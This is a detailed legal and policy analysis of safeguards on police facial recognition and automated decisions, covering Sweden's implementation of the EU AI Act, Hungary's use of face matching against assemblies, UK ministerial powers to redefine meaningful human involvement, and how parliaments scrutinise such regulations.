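Police can start without a permit if delay would be dangerous, provided they record why and apply for one within 24 hours. If they stop before anyone has decided whether to grant one, they or the prosecutor must still report the use, and a prosecutor or court then examines whether it was justified. A statute could easily omit this reporting rule, which would let police run a search for three hours, switch it off and never have to explain it.

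If a search was unjustified, police must delete the data, but deletion does not erase what officers have already learned, such as a person's location. In *Promemorian Polisens användning av AI för ansiktsigenkänning i realtid* (2025), the Chancellor of Justice (Justitiekanslern), who acts as the government's legal ombudsman, suggested considering a further restriction modelled on the rules for secret surveillance, but the final law does not include one.

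People whom police find during an investigation or prosecution have a right to be told once this would no longer harm the case. If secrecy still prevents notice after 18 months, a final decision follows, and they may never be told. People found through intelligence work get no notice. The government argued that such work is forward-looking and that telling people would defeat its purpose. That is a better reason to delay notice than to withhold it permanently.

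The ordinance that accompanies the law, Svensk författningssamling's *Förordning om användning av AI-system för ansiktsigenkänning i realtid för brottsbekämpande ändamål* (2026), requires agencies to notify the privacy authority of every search they begin and to disclose if they began it without a permit.

Sweden's parliament put one condition, the duty to register the system, in a separate statute, Svensk författningssamling's *Lag om ändring i lagen (2026:806) om användning av AI-system för ansiktsigenkänning* (2026), which takes effect on a day the government chooses, apart from the other conditions. The reason is probably innocent, since registration is part of the EU's delayed high-risk regime. Still, the executive decides when a national safeguard starts, and the statute sets no latest date.

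The first deployment was due in Malmö. Gräsberg (2026), in *Då införs AI-ansiktsigenkänning i realtid*, reported on 10 August that real-time facial recognition would be in use there in the autumn, citing the local radio station P4 Malmöhus. There is no public confirmation that police have carried out a search. The notifications to the privacy authority would show whether they have, but the ordinance does not require anyone to publish them.

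### Is a prosecutor independent enough?

In Sweden, a court decides whether to grant a permit if police want to investigate or prosecute a crime, and a prosecutor decides if they want to prevent or detect one, or to find someone who has a sentence to serve. Whether a prosecutor can lawfully make this decision depends on what Article 5(3) means by a "judicial authority", which the Act does not define.

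The government argued that Swedish prosecutors act independently of the executive, have a statutory duty of objectivity and already issue European arrest warrants as a judicial authority. They also approve some access to communications data for intelligence work and are on call for urgent decisions, whereas the courts have no round-the-clock service. The Prosecution Authority wanted its prosecutors to decide every case, partly because a single event can pass from prevention to investigation within minutes, which would then require a new permit from a different body.

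Human rights groups and the Chancellor of Justice were not convinced. The Chancellor said the case for prosecutors was uncertain under EU law and warned that a later ruling against them could lead to damages claims and disrupt the justice system.

EU case law uses two tests of independence, and Swedish prosecutors do better on the first than on the second. For arrest warrants, the EU's Court of Justice mainly asks whether a minister could give the prosecutor instructions, and it accepted Swedish prosecutors in 2019. Its test for police access to phone location data is stricter. In *Prokuratuur*, a 2021 case from Estonia, it held that whoever authorises access must be a third party to the investigation, which rules out a prosecutor who directs the investigation and may bring the case to trial. Authorising live facial recognition is more like authorising access to location data than issuing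 an arrest warrant, because it determines whether police may search for someone in data about many other people.

On that stricter test, Sweden was right to have a court decide on permits for investigations. Åberg's inquiry had said that a prosecutor leading an investigation is not independent of the police, which surprised the Prosecution Authority. Prosecutors' permits to find convicted people seem fairly likely to pass the test, because prosecutors are not in charge of enforcing sentences. Their permits for prevention are doubtful, because although the prosecutor who signs the permit does no intelligence work, a colleague may later prosecute crimes that the search uncovers. The authority says it can assign these decisions to separate prosecutors, as it already does for some secret surveillance, and that would help.

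The wording of the AI Act slightly favours Sweden. It requires a "judicial authority", the term EU law uses for prosecutors who issue arrest warrants, whereas the phone data cases require a court. Swedish prosecutors may therefore qualify, but a legislature that wants to be sure should use a duty judge for every permit. The cost is modest, and it would avoid changing authorities halfway through a search.

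Another weakness is that nobody can appeal against a permit from a Swedish prosecutor. In court cases the prosecutor can appeal against a refusal, but no lawyer represents the people being filmed. The government considered such a lawyer unnecessary because the software only analyses footage that police already hold. That reasoning understates what the software adds, since no team of officers could compare every face in a city with a photograph.

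### Hungary and the meaning of "real-time"

In March 2025, by contrast, Hungary's parliament extended police use of facial recognition to all petty offences. The same package allowed police to ban assemblies that breach a 2021 law restricting the depiction of homosexuality to minors, with Budapest Pride the obvious target. It also made attending a banned assembly a petty offence, with a fine of up to 200,000 forints (about €500).

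If the Hungarian searches count as real-time, they clearly break Article 5. Attending a march is not in Annex II and carries no four-year sentence, and the package did not provide for an independent body to authorise each search. The legal dispute is therefore about timing. Hungarian police send images to a state forensic institute, which compares them with a database of official photographs. The government can argue that this is retrospective identification, which the ban does not cover. Civil liberties groups argued that an automated comparison can return a name while the march is still under way, and that the threat of a fine deters people from marching however long the match takes.

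The definition of "real-time" covers short delays, so it supports the groups if police get names during the event and the government if the images wait until the following week. The answer depends on how quickly the institute works, which only the Hungarian authorities can document.

According to Giannini and Tas, police who search recorded footage can apply for authorisation up to 48 hours after the use, even without an emergency, and need no authorisation to identify a potential suspect for the first time. These rules are part of the AI Act's high-risk regime, which does not apply to police systems until December 2027. A government that successfully argues that it is searching recorded footage, rather than identifying people in real time, therefore avoids nearly all of the Act for now, but human rights law still applies. In *Glukhin v. Russia* (2023), the European Court of Human Rights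 condemned the use of facial recognition to identify and arrest a peaceful protester.

A drafter can avoid the Hungarian problem by basing the conditions on the purpose of the search. A rule banning the use of face matching to identify people at a peaceful assembly, whether live or afterwards, would prevent disputes about timing.

### Which other countries have acted

In May 2024 no EU country had explicitly allowed live facial recognition in public, according to *How to fight Biometric Mass Surveillance after the AI Act* (2024), a guide from EDRi, a network of digital rights groups. Sweden has since passed a law on it. Italy has begun using the technology, according to McConvey's *Italy switches on real-time facial recognition* (1 October 2026). Hungary has a law that does not follow the AI Act's conditions. France's law on algorithmic video surveillance is not counted here because it does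 not authorise facial recognition.

There is less to report about countries refusing the exceptions. EDRi saw strong support in Austria and Germany in 2024 for keeping them out of national law, and its Slovenian affiliate asked for stricter national rules in EDRi's *The AI Act isn't enough* (2025). Neither is a statutory ban, but a member state does not need one, because the EU ban applies in full unless its parliament passes a law allowing exceptions. Denmark's opt-out from EU justice policy exempts it from Article 5(1)(h) altogether, and Ireland has a partial opt-out. A complete count would require the national laws that governments send to the Commission, which the Act does not oblige the Commission to publish.

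### Using a system before its assessment is finished

The conditions in Article 5 govern what police do with a system, whereas Article 46 allows a derogation for high-risk systems whose conformity assessment is still under way. The market surveillance authority can grant this derogation for public security, but also to protect life and health, the environment, or key industrial assets and infrastructure.

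The authority may grant the derogation only if it concludes that the system meets the Act's substantive requirements. Article 46 therefore formally allows earlier use without lowering the standard, but the authority has to reach its conclusion before the assessment designed to establish compliance has finished. For police biometric systems, the same authority may also carry out that assessment, in which case it would be reviewing its own earlier conclusion.

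In an emergency, police can skip even this step and ask for permission during or after use. They must ask "without undue delay", but there is no 24-hour limit. If the authority refuses, they must stop and discard the results.

Only governments and the Commission can trigger a review of the derogation, and a person whom the system picks out has no part in it. The authority must inform the Commission and the other member states of the permission, leaving out sensitive operational data, and they have 15 days to object. If nobody objects, the permission counts as justified. If someone does, the Commission consults the government and the companies involved, then decides whether the permission is justified. The authority must withdraw it if the Commission finds that it isn't. The limited notice weakens this review, because another government can hardly object to a police system without being told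 what the police do with it.

Article 46 does not lift any of the bans in Article 5. A police force could use it to start live facial recognition with a product that has not had a conformity assessment, but the force would still need a national law, a permitted purpose and an authorisation. Article 46 relaxes the high-risk rules, so it will have little effect until those rules apply to police.

### What an outsider can check

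Article 5 has a lot of conditions, but they differ in how far anyone outside the police can verify them.

| Condition | What someone outside the police can check | What depends on the police's account |
|---|---|---|
| National law | Anyone can read the grounds and limits | Nothing |
| Rights assessment | The regulator can read it | The risks and error rates it describes |
| Registration | The Commission and national authorities can see the entry, in a closed section | Whether the entry matches the system in use |
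| Authorisation | The court or prosecutor holds a reasoned decision | The facts in the application |
| 24-hour rule | The regulator can compare start and application times | The start time, and the claim that the search could not wait |
| Deletion | A regulator can inspect the servers | Whether copies remain elsewhere |
| Notification | The regulator can compare notices with permits | Searches that police neither apply for nor report |

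The most useful check is to compare two sets of records. In Sweden, a court or prosecutor keeps the permits and the privacy authority receives the notifications, so a search that appears in only one set should prompt questions. Neither the law nor the ordinance requires anyone to make this comparison. A search missing from both sets will be discovered only through the system's own logs, a whistleblower or a trial. A legislature could make such searches easier to detect by requiring logs that the police cannot edit and giving the regulator direct access to them.

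The permit is a weaker check than it looks because a judge can test whether the reasons are good enough but usually has to accept that the informant exists, that the photograph shows the right man and that ordinary methods have failed. As with intelligence warrants, the judge may also have no reliable figures for the software's error rate.

The annual reports, as the Act describes them, will not fill this gap. The Act requires the reporting template to include the number of authorisation decisions and their results, but does not mention false matches. A country could report 200 permits and no refusals without showing whether the cameras had led officers to 150 suspects or to 150 people matched by mistake. In Sweden, the Left and the Greens wanted an evaluation that could count false matches and show whether some groups were affected more than others. The justice committee declined, noting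 that the government planned a review about three years after the law began. Police could publish these totals without revealing individual operations.

Individual permits also don't address the combined effect of many searches. Article 5 requires each search to be assessed separately, for one person and one period, which made sense when searching was expensive. As the software improves, a force could run 300 lawful searches at once on the same cameras. Each might be proportionate, but together they would amount to permanent scanning of the whole city. The Chancellor of Justice similarly warned that surveillance laws that look reasonable individually can go too far in combination. A drafter could require every application to state how many other searches are running in the same area, and let the court refuse on that ground alone.

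## Limiting ministers' power to change safeguards by regulation

Many national laws are easier to loosen than Article 5 of the AI Act because they let a minister change the safeguards by regulation. How much protection remains depends on the wording of that power. The UK's rules on automated decisions are a useful example because successive governments put two versions of the power to Parliament within two years.

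Two sets of rules cover "significant" decisions that a computer takes without "meaningful human involvement". Articles 22A to 22D of the UK GDPR, the general data protection law Britain kept after leaving the EU, apply to companies and most public bodies. Sections 50A to 50D of the Data Protection Act 2018 apply to the police and other law enforcement bodies. Article 22C lists four safeguards: the organisation must tell people about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Section 50C repeats the list. The minister's powers are in Article 22D and section 50D.

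### From "vary" to "add"

The Conservative government's Data Protection and Digital Information Bill of 2023 would have let the minister add safeguards, vary the four listed, and remove any added by earlier regulations. In its memorandum on the powers, *Data Protection and Digital Information Bill*, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology argued that the minister could not remove the original four and so could not weaken people's protection.

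The House of Lords Delegated Powers and Regulatory Reform Committee disagreed in February 2024, saying that a minister with power to vary a safeguard could limit it to a narrow range of decisions or circumstances. For instance, regulations could keep the right to human intervention on the list but confine it to decisions that cost someone more than £5,000, so that most people would lose it. The committee asked for a non-regression condition, under which the minister could use the power only if doing so did not reduce the protection that Article 22C gives to "a data subject who is subject to automated decision-making". It wanted the same condition for the police.

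Labour, then in opposition, tabled amendments to add the condition. In the debate of 27 March 2024, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Grand Committee* (2024), the minister, Viscount Camrose, said that if the government had wanted to diminish the safeguards, it would have said so openly in the bill. But he accepted that varying them risked diminishing them, and promised to look for a way to meet the concern. Labour did not press the amendments, and the bill lapsed at the general election that summer.

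Labour won the election, and Baroness Jones of Whitchurch, who had tabled the amendments, became one of the ministers in charge of the replacement bill. The Data (Use and Access) Bill, introduced on 23 October 2024, no longer let the minister "vary" the safeguards. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Data (Use and Access) Bill*, the memorandum published with it, says the government considered the committee's February report and changed some powers in response. The change to the safeguards power matches that report most clearly. The Delegated Powers and Regulatory Reform Committee's *9th Report* (2024), on the new bill, cannot have prompted the change because it was published on 28 November, five weeks after the bill was introduced.

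Under section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, regulations about the safeguards can require extra measures, supplement the existing ones (for example, by setting out how and when an organisation must act), and specify measures that do *not* satisfy a safeguard. They cannot declare that a measure is sufficient, as the 2023 bill would have allowed. Under that bill, a minister could have declared that an unmonitored web form gives people a chance to make representations. Article 22D(4) also forbids these regulations from amending Article 22C. Section 50D has no matching ban for the police, but it permits amendments only to section 50A, so the effect should be the same.

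| What regulations can do | 2023 bill | 2025 Act |
|---|---|---|
| Change the four safeguards | Add to them or vary them | Add to them or supplement them |
| Say what satisfies a safeguard | Yes, in either direction | Only what does not |
| Amend the list of safeguards | Yes | No |
| Define "meaningful human involvement" | Yes, in either direction | Yes, in either direction |
| Define "similarly significant effect" | Yes, in either direction | Yes, in either direction |
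| Amend the statutory text of those definitions | Yes | Only for the police |

The new safeguards power is also narrower than the one it replaced, which let ministers amend the safeguards as well as add to them. A small gap remains, because a requirement that supplements a safeguard can weaken it in practice. Article 22C sets no deadline for contesting a decision, but the department's 2024 memorandum says that regulations could set time limits, and that "it might be reasonable" to expect people to contest decisions more promptly where those decisions need swift handling. If regulations required a police force to accept challenges for at least 48 hours, this would formally be an extra duty on the force, but many forces would stop accepting challenges once the 48 hours had passed. A drafter could prevent this by providing that time limits bind only the organisation.

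### What the minister can still define

The redraft protected the list of safeguards but not the definitions that determine when they apply. Article 22D(1) lets the minister specify by regulation when there "is, or is not, to be taken to be" meaningful human involvement. Article 22D(2) gives the minister the same choice about whether a kind of decision has a "similarly significant effect", the test for decisions that matter to people without changing their legal position. Section 50D(1) and (2) repeat both powers in the rules for the police, and section 50D(3) lets the minister use them to change the definitions in section 50A.

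Suppose a police force uses software to score how likely people are to commit violence, and puts the 300 highest scorers on a list for home visits. Every Monday an officer approves the whole list in ten minutes, or two seconds per name. On any ordinary reading, that is not meaningful involvement. If putting someone on the list counts as a significant decision, the safeguards in section 50C apply unless the police exemption in section 50C(3) covers the case.

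The minister then makes regulations that treat human involvement as meaningful whenever a trained officer had an opportunity to reject the software's recommendation. The officer had that opportunity 300 times, so the decisions no longer count as solely automated. Although section 50C is unchanged, the force no longer has to tell anyone about the decisions, listen to objections or have someone reconsider them. The same regulations could also weaken the check in the police exemption, which is later reconsideration by a human, because section 50D(1) lets the minister define meaningful involvement there too.

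Section 80 already has a similar test for the intelligence services, whose decisions count as entirely automated only if the process gives no human an opportunity to "accept, reject or influence" them. Parliament chose that test openly, in an Act, but a minister could extend much the same test to the police by regulation.

The phrase "to be taken to be" makes such regulations hard to challenge as untrue, because it lets the law treat human involvement as meaningful whether or not it is. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, said of the 2023 bill that a minister could deem a decision to have had meaningful human involvement even if nobody had actively reviewed it.

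The power over "similarly significant effect" is narrower than some critics suggest, because a decision also counts as significant if it has a *legal* effect, which the minister cannot redefine. The Public Law Project, a legal charity, feared that a minister could declare interim decisions insignificant, such as a benefits department automatically suspending someone's Universal Credit because a computer predicts fraud. But stopping a payment to which someone is entitled probably has a legal effect. Clement-Jones chose a better example, the algorithm that downgraded many school-leavers' exam results in 2020, since a grade can decide whether a student gets a university place without altering any legal right. In policing, a risk score or a place on a watch list may have no legal effect, unlike an arrest. Predictive software typically produces outputs of this kind, so the power matters most for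 the systems that police are most likely to automate.

Critics proposed several ways to limit the definitions. When Labour was in opposition, Jones tabled a minimum standard for meaningful involvement, under which the reviewer would have to be competent and trained, understand the data and have the authority to change the decision. Labour's own bill left this out. The Public Law Project asked for it again, as a minimum that regulations could not change. The Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies data and AI, proposed a shorter version in its *Policy briefing* (2025) and wanted the data protection regulator to publish guidance on both terms.

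Clement-Jones made the neatest proposal in March 2024. His Amendment 53 would have deleted the words "is, or" from the power over human involvement. The minister could then have ruled that rubber-stamping a decision is not meaningful involvement, which brings cases under the safeguards, but could not have ruled that it is. He withdrew the amendment after the debate. The 2025 Act uses the same one-way technique for the measures that satisfy a safeguard, so the government evidently knew how to draft such a limit.

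Section 80 has been fully in force since 5 February 2026. As of early December 2026, ministers do not appear to have made any regulations under Article 22D or section 50D. They have brought other regulations under the Act to Parliament, but the sets listed in UK Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (Consequential and Other Amendments) Regulations 2025* (2026) and Westminster Brief's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (Consequential Amendments and Transitional Provision) Regulations* (2026) mainly adjust other legislation to fit the Act.

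### The case for flexibility

The government justified the definition powers by pointing to the variety of automated decisions. A lender, a hospital and a police force may all use profiling, and it may settle the outcome in one case and barely influence it in another. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology said that an Act could not deal with each case in the time available, and that evidence about these systems would grow as more organisations adopted them. Regulations would let ministers respond to that evidence and clarify how the law applies to organisations and the public. The department added that society's view of which decisions are significant may change. It gave a similar reason for the safeguards power, saying that a one-month deadline for providing information may be sensible for some decisions but far too late for others.

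The law needs to be clearer about what counts as meaningful human involvement, and the critics' own evidence supports this. The Public Law Project lists reviewers who lack the technical knowledge to understand a system, the authority to overrule it or the time to check it. Any of these shortcomings can lead to litigation over whether a human was meaningfully involved. In the *SCHUFA* case of December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit score could itself be an automated decision if the lender relied on it heavily. Banks still have to guess how much reliance is too much. Regulations could tell them in months, whereas a court case might take years.

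delli Santi (2025), in *DUA Bill*, a briefing for the campaign group Open Rights Group, replied that the regulator and the courts can adapt the law to new technology and are better suited to it because they are independent of party politics. That is a good answer where the law is merely unclear, though the regulator's guidance does not bind a court. He also argued that the powers were either useless or dangerous. If ministers never used them, the bill did not need them, and if ministers did use them, the EU would withdraw its finding that British data protection is good enough for personal data to flow freely from the EU. This overlooks the uses that add protection, such as a regulation declaring that two seconds per name is not a review.

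More capable AI gives the government a stronger argument for the definition power than any in its memoranda. The Ada Lovelace Institute cites a 2024 study by Sele and Chugunova, which found that putting a human in the loop made people more willing to accept automated decisions but generally made the decisions less accurate. If software becomes much better than its reviewers, a law that requires meaningful human involvement may preserve mistakes. The institute expected ministers to be tempted to use the power where a human cannot practicably influence a system or would make it perform worse.

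But a definition is the wrong tool for this problem, because it removes all four safeguards at once. If human reviewers make decisions worse, that is a reason to reconsider human review, but people should still be told that a computer put them on a list and be able to point out that it has confused them with someone else. A minister who wants to replace human review with something better should have to ask Parliament to amend that safeguard, since only Parliament can do so under the 2025 Act.

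### Extending the list of lawful purposes

The Lords committee had less success with another power in the same two bills. An organisation needs a lawful ground to process personal data, and companies often rely on their "legitimate interests", which they must weigh against the rights of the people concerned. Both bills created a new ground of "recognised legitimate interests", under which organisations don't have to do this weighing for purposes listed in an annex. The list includes national security, public security, defence and the protection of vulnerable people.

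A shopping centre might want to give months of camera footage to a firm that builds crowd-monitoring software for public security. Under the ordinary ground, it must weigh whether this would be fair to the shoppers, while the new ground requires only that the processing be necessary for the listed purpose. The minister can add purposes to the list by regulation. The government says that worries about liability can lead organisations to delay or stop important processing, and that the weighing test might cause trouble for other purposes too.

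In February 2024, the committee recommended removing this power. It said that the grounds for lawful processing are central to data protection law and that ministers should not be able to change them by regulation. It also doubted that new difficulties would arise with a weighing test that had been in the UK GDPR from the start.

The new government kept the power but let the minister add a purpose only if they consider the processing necessary to safeguard one of the objectives in Article 23(1)(c) to (j) of the UK GDPR. These include public security and the prevention of crime, but also "important objectives of general public interest", such as economic ones. Almost any policy that a minister would defend in public would probably pass this test.

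In November 2024 the committee again called the power inappropriate and recommended removing it, according to the Public Law Project. It said the same of a similar power to decide which new uses of data count as compatible with the original purpose. The government's response was published in January 2025 as the Delegated Powers and Regulatory Reform Committee's *12th Report* (2025), but both powers became law. Neither appears in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Supplementary Delegated Powers Memorandum*, which covers the powers that changed in the Commons.

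The power to extend the list also interacts with the power to define meaningful human involvement. Article 22B(4) forbids an organisation from taking a significant decision solely by computer if it processed the data under the new ground. This is a valuable protection because it keeps data that was never subject to the weighing test out of fully automated decisions. But it applies only where no human was meaningfully involved, and the minister can define what counts as meaningful. A minister could therefore add a purpose to the list and then declare a cursory check meaningful, and the ban would not apply to decisions that received such a check. Anyone reviewing a bill should read its powers together, since each may look tolerable alone.

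### How the EU limits the Commission

The EU AI Act has the kind of condition that the Lords committee wanted, and applies it to the rules that decide which systems the safeguards cover. Under Article 6(3), a system on the high-risk list is exempt from the high-risk duties if it poses no significant risk of harm and meets one of four conditions: it performs a narrow procedural task, improves the result of finished human work, looks for patterns in past human decisions without replacing the human assessment, or prepares material for an assessment. These four conditions have much the same effect as the British definition of meaningful human involvement, because they exempt systems that supposedly leave the real decision to people.

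The European Commission can change the conditions, but the Act makes it easier to tighten them than to loosen them. Under Article 6(6), the Commission *may* add or modify a condition if there is "concrete and reliable evidence" of listed systems that pose no significant risk. Under Article 6(7), it *must* delete a condition if the same quality of evidence shows that this is necessary to maintain protection. Article 6(8) prohibits any change that decreases the "overall level of protection" of health, safety and fundamental rights.

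Article 7 applies a similar scheme to the high-risk list. The Commission can add a use within the areas the list already covers if its risk is at least equal to that of uses already listed. It can remove a use only if the system no longer poses a significant risk and the removal does not lower overall protection. It cannot change the rule that a listed system is always high-risk if it profiles people. The British Act only requires organisations to consider how far a decision rests on profiling, and a definition made by regulation could make even that requirement pointless.

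To add a condition exempting systems from the high-risk rules when an officer can reject their results, the Commission would need evidence that such systems pose no significant risk. Even then, the condition could not exempt the software used by the force that approves 300 names in ten minutes, because that software profiles people. A British minister needs no evidence and does not have to pass a test of overall protection. The committee's proposal would not have closed this gap, because its non-regression condition applied only to the safeguards power, not to the definition powers.

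### Who decides whether protection has fallen

The British and European non-regression conditions seem to use different tests for whether protection has fallen. The committee's condition protects "a data subject", which suggests that no individual may end up worse off, while the AI Act protects the "overall level", which allows gains in one place to offset losses in another. The Commission could arguably release one kind of police software from the rules, tighten them for another, and say that the overall level had not fallen.

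Suppose a government wants to replace the human reviewers of benefit decisions with a second AI model. Of every 100 wrong decisions, the humans correct 5 and the model would correct 20. Claimants as a group would gain, but those whose errors the model missed could no longer put their case to a person. The change might well satisfy the European test and would probably fail the committee's. Drafters have to choose between these results, and will face the choice more often as models improve. An overall test suits technical requirements, such as how often to test a system or how many errors to tolerate. It is less suited to the rights to know about a decision and to contest it, because these belong to individuals and a gain for someone else does little to make up for losing them.

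In the UK, the minister who wants the change would be the first to judge whether it reduces protection, advised by officials who may have read their own power too favourably. In 2023 the department thought that "vary" could not mean "weaken", but the committee concluded from the same clause that it could. The minister must consult the Information Commissioner before making regulations but does not have to follow the advice. Parliament then votes on the regulations as a whole, and the Commons has not rejected any since 1979, according to a Hansard Society report that delli Santi cites.

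The wording also affects what a court can review. If regulations are valid only where they "would not have the effect of" reducing protection, a court can decide for itself whether they reduce it. If they are valid wherever the minister "considers" a test met, as with the recognised legitimate interests, a court will mostly ask whether the minister's view was reasonable. A duty to "have regard" to people's interests is weaker still, because a minister can consider interests such as children's needs and then override them. Baroness Kidron, an independent peer, asked Camrose in the March 2024 debate whether having regard set the same bar as "ensuring no diminution of standards". He answered that ministers would have to consult the regulator.

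In the same debate, Camrose said the bill was meant to regulate outcomes instead of prescribing a process. Jones asked where the outcomes were listed, and Camrose replied that there was no single list. Without one, it is hard to check a minister's claim that a new process protects people just as well.

A drafter could deal with much of this in the power itself. It could let regulations bring a decision under the safeguards but not take one out, as Amendment 53 proposed for human involvement. The government could fairly object that organisations also need to know when their human review is good enough. The statute could meet that objection by letting the minister approve a type of review, but only if the reviewer has the competence, time and authority to change the result. It could also require the minister to publish, with the draft regulations, the Information Commissioner's opinion and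 an estimate of how many decisions the safeguards cover now and would cover afterwards. For the force with the weekly list, the estimate would be 300 decisions now and none afterwards.

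## Choosing a scrutiny procedure, and how often it stops anything

A bill that lets ministers change AI safeguards by regulation must also specify how Parliament will check the regulations. British drafters usually choose between the negative and affirmative procedures, but the options range from no check to requiring a new Act.

### What each procedure costs in time

| Procedure | What Parliament can do | How long it takes |
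|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing, short of passing an Act | The minister can sign and act on the same day |
| Negative | Annul the regulations within 40 days | By convention, at least 21 days before they take effect |
| Affirmative | Approve or refuse a draft | Usually four to six weeks |
| Enhanced | Comment on a proposal, then approve or refuse the final draft | Often three months or more |
| New Act | Amend every line | Usually most of a year, but days in an emergency |

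The Study of Parliament Group's *Evidence on delegated legislation 1996* (1996) notes that some statutory instruments fall under neither of the two ordinary procedures.

Enhanced procedures vary between Acts. One of the strongest is in the Legislative and Regulatory Reform Act 2006, which lets ministers amend Acts to remove regulatory burdens. Under the fullest version of this procedure, committees have 60 days to comment on a draft order before the minister can ask for approval, and the minister can revise the order in response. A committee of either House can also recommend that the order go no further, which stops it in that House unless the House votes to overrule the committee. With ordinary regulations, a critical committee report has no effect unless a majority acts on it.

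The UK Parliament can pass a new Act quickly. The Data (Use and Access) Bill took about eight months, from October 2024 to June 2025, but the Coronavirus Act 2020 took six days. EU laws take longer, averaging 20 months from proposal to signature according to the European Parliament's activity report for 2019 to 2024, and 39 months if they needed a second reading (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2024). A delegated act under the AI Act has to wait only three to six months for objections. But the "Digital Omnibus", which revised the AI Act itself, took only about eight months from its proposal in November 2025, so the average overstates the delay when governments badly want a change.

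Some bills require the affirmative procedure only the first time a minister uses a power, and the negative procedure after that. The Lords Constitution Committee criticised this in UK Parliament's *The Legislative Process* because a later use may be just as far-reaching as the first. A minister could hold a vote on regulations exempting one small facial recognition trial, then exempt every police force in the country without a vote.

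### Rejections in London, Brussels and Canberra

Campaigners often cite the Hansard Society for the fact that the House of Commons has not rejected a statutory instrument since 1979. A ministerial answer in Hansard (1991), the official report of parliamentary debates, supports this, listing only one successful motion to annul an instrument since 1979, on 31 October of that year. Hodder Education's *The dangers of delegated legislation*, which reports a 2016 lecture by the former Lord Chief Justice Igor Judge, still gives 1979 as the year of the last rejection. As of early December 2026, the Commons does not appear to have rejected another.

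Judge counted 17 rejections by either House out of 170,000 instruments made since 1950, or one in 10,000. This ratio slightly exaggerates how rare rejection is, because the total seems to include instruments that neither House could reject. The Lords have rejected six instruments since 1968. Three of these, listed in Hansard (2002), concerned sanctions on Southern Rhodesia and the rules for London's elections. When the Lords refused in 2015 to approve cuts to tax credits, the government threatened to curb their powers, which gives peers a reason not to reject instruments.

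MPs depend on the government for time to debate negative instruments. *End of session SI debate spree highlights shortcomings of scrutiny process* (Fox and Fowler, 2021) reports that MPs held such debates on three successive days in April 2021, which gave a last-minute boost to the government's record for the 2019–21 session. It argues that the government's control of the timetable undermines MPs' scrutiny. *Why MPs need our proposals to reform the delegated legislation system* (Fowler, 2023) describes two contested instruments that MPs never debated, one on trade with Northern Ireland and one on Scotland's gender recognition bill.

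EU vetoes are more common, but still rare. The European Parliament blocked 16, or just under 1 per cent, of the 1,713 delegated acts it received between the end of 2009, when the Lisbon Treaty introduced such acts, and mid-2024. *Overriding the European Commission's rulemaking* (Kaeding 2017) reports that the Council had blocked two out of 545 by April 2017, one on the Galileo satellite system and the other on a format for reporting research spending.

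Members of the European Parliament (MEPs) try to block acts more often than they succeed, partly because an objection needs a majority of all members, including those who are absent. In October 2025, an objection to the definition of low-carbon hydrogen got 180 votes, with 373 against (Agence Europe, *MEPs back delegated act on low-carbon hydrogen*, 2025). A month later, three objections to a definition of prohibited weapons also failed.

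MEPs can veto an act only as a whole, even when they object to just part of it. In July 2026, they voted by 388 to 248 to block an act on phasing out certain biofuels, as HowTheyVote.eu's *Objection pursuant to Rule 114(3)* (2026) records. According to the European Parliament's summary, they wanted the Commission to reconsider how it classified soybeans but had no objection to phasing down palm oil fuels.

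In Australia, either house of parliament can disallow all or part of an instrument within 15 sitting days. A house that objected to one police exemption could therefore remove it and leave the rest of the regulations in force. But the government can exempt its own instruments from disallowance. In 2020, 17.4 per cent were exempt, according to Accountability Round Table's *Section 2. Accountability Mechanisms*.

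In Parliament of Australia's *Standing order 23(4A)*, the Senate committee that scrutinises delegated legislation says that exempting an instrument from disallowance is justified only in exceptional circumstances, which the government should explain in detail. The committee singles out exempt instruments that limit individual rights. In June 2021, after the committee finished an inquiry into exemptions, the Senate adopted three of its recommendations, according to Parliament of Australia's *Annual Report 2021*. One of them made exemption from disallowance an explicit ground for the committee's scrutiny. This helps the committee to object, but the Senate still cannot disallow an exempt instrument.

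### One security instrument, from draft to approval

The Data Protection Act 2018 (Qualifying Competent Authorities) Regulations 2025 followed the affirmative procedure. They list the bodies that can join an intelligence service in applying for a designation notice. The list therefore helps determine which police AI can move from the ordinary safeguards to the looser rules for intelligence services.

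The Home Office laid the draft on 7 July 2025. It covers 23 authorities, and most are unsurprising: local police forces, counter-terrorism and military police, the British Transport Police, the Civil Nuclear Constabulary, the National Crime Agency, and the prison and probation services. It also covers the Parole Board, HM Revenue and Customs, and the Land Registry.

A small Commons committee debated the regulations on 9 September (Hansard, *Draft Data Protection Act 2018 (Qualifying Competent Authorities) Regulations 2025*, 2025). Sarah Jones, the Home Office minister, said that an intelligence service and a police force investigating the same people could not work from one shared set of data. Each had to keep its own copy and send updates to the other. She said that reports on the terrorist attacks at Manchester Arena in 2017 and Fishmongers' Hall in London in 2019 had highlighted the need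 for closer working. The law had allowed joint control of data until 2018. The Information Commissioner's Office was content with the list of authorities.

Jones would not explain in public why any particular body was on the list. She said that each had a "reasonable potential" to need a joint arrangement and that the subject was too sensitive for more detail. Kit Malthouse, a Conservative former policing minister, replied that the list might as well have read, "Whoever we decide. Don't ask questions." He was most worried about tax and property records. He asked who would supervise the sharing, and whether computers would scan millions of records for suspicious patterns or check only those of particular suspects. Martin Wrigley, a Liberal Democrat, asked how many bodies could share one notice, how long a notice would last, and whether the data could go into AI systems such as Palantir's.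 Another member asked what statistics Parliament would receive.

Some of the answers were clear. A notice can last up to five years with an annual review by the minister, it can cover any number of bodies, and the government will publish it. Jones responded to the worry about mass scanning with a general assurance that applicants would have to show a need for continued, real-time access. She promised to write to Malthouse about supervision. He had also asked who the Provost Marshal for serious crime, who is on the list, was. She said that each service's military police is headed by a provost marshal, which does not explain the serious crime post, and offered to send him more information.

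The committee agreed to the draft, and the Commons approved it the next day without a vote (TheyWorkForYou, 2025). Only two peers spoke when a Lords committee considered it on 17 September (Parallel Parliament, 2025). Lord Hanson of Flint spoke for the government, and Lord Cameron of Lochiel, for the Conservatives, supported the regulations but asked whether the bodies were ready to work together. Hanson moved the formal approval motion in the full House on 18 September. Judging from the length of the transcripts, the Commons debate lasted a little over 20 minutes and the Lords debate about ten. The process took 73 days, longer than the usual four to six weeks, because it ran through the summer recess.

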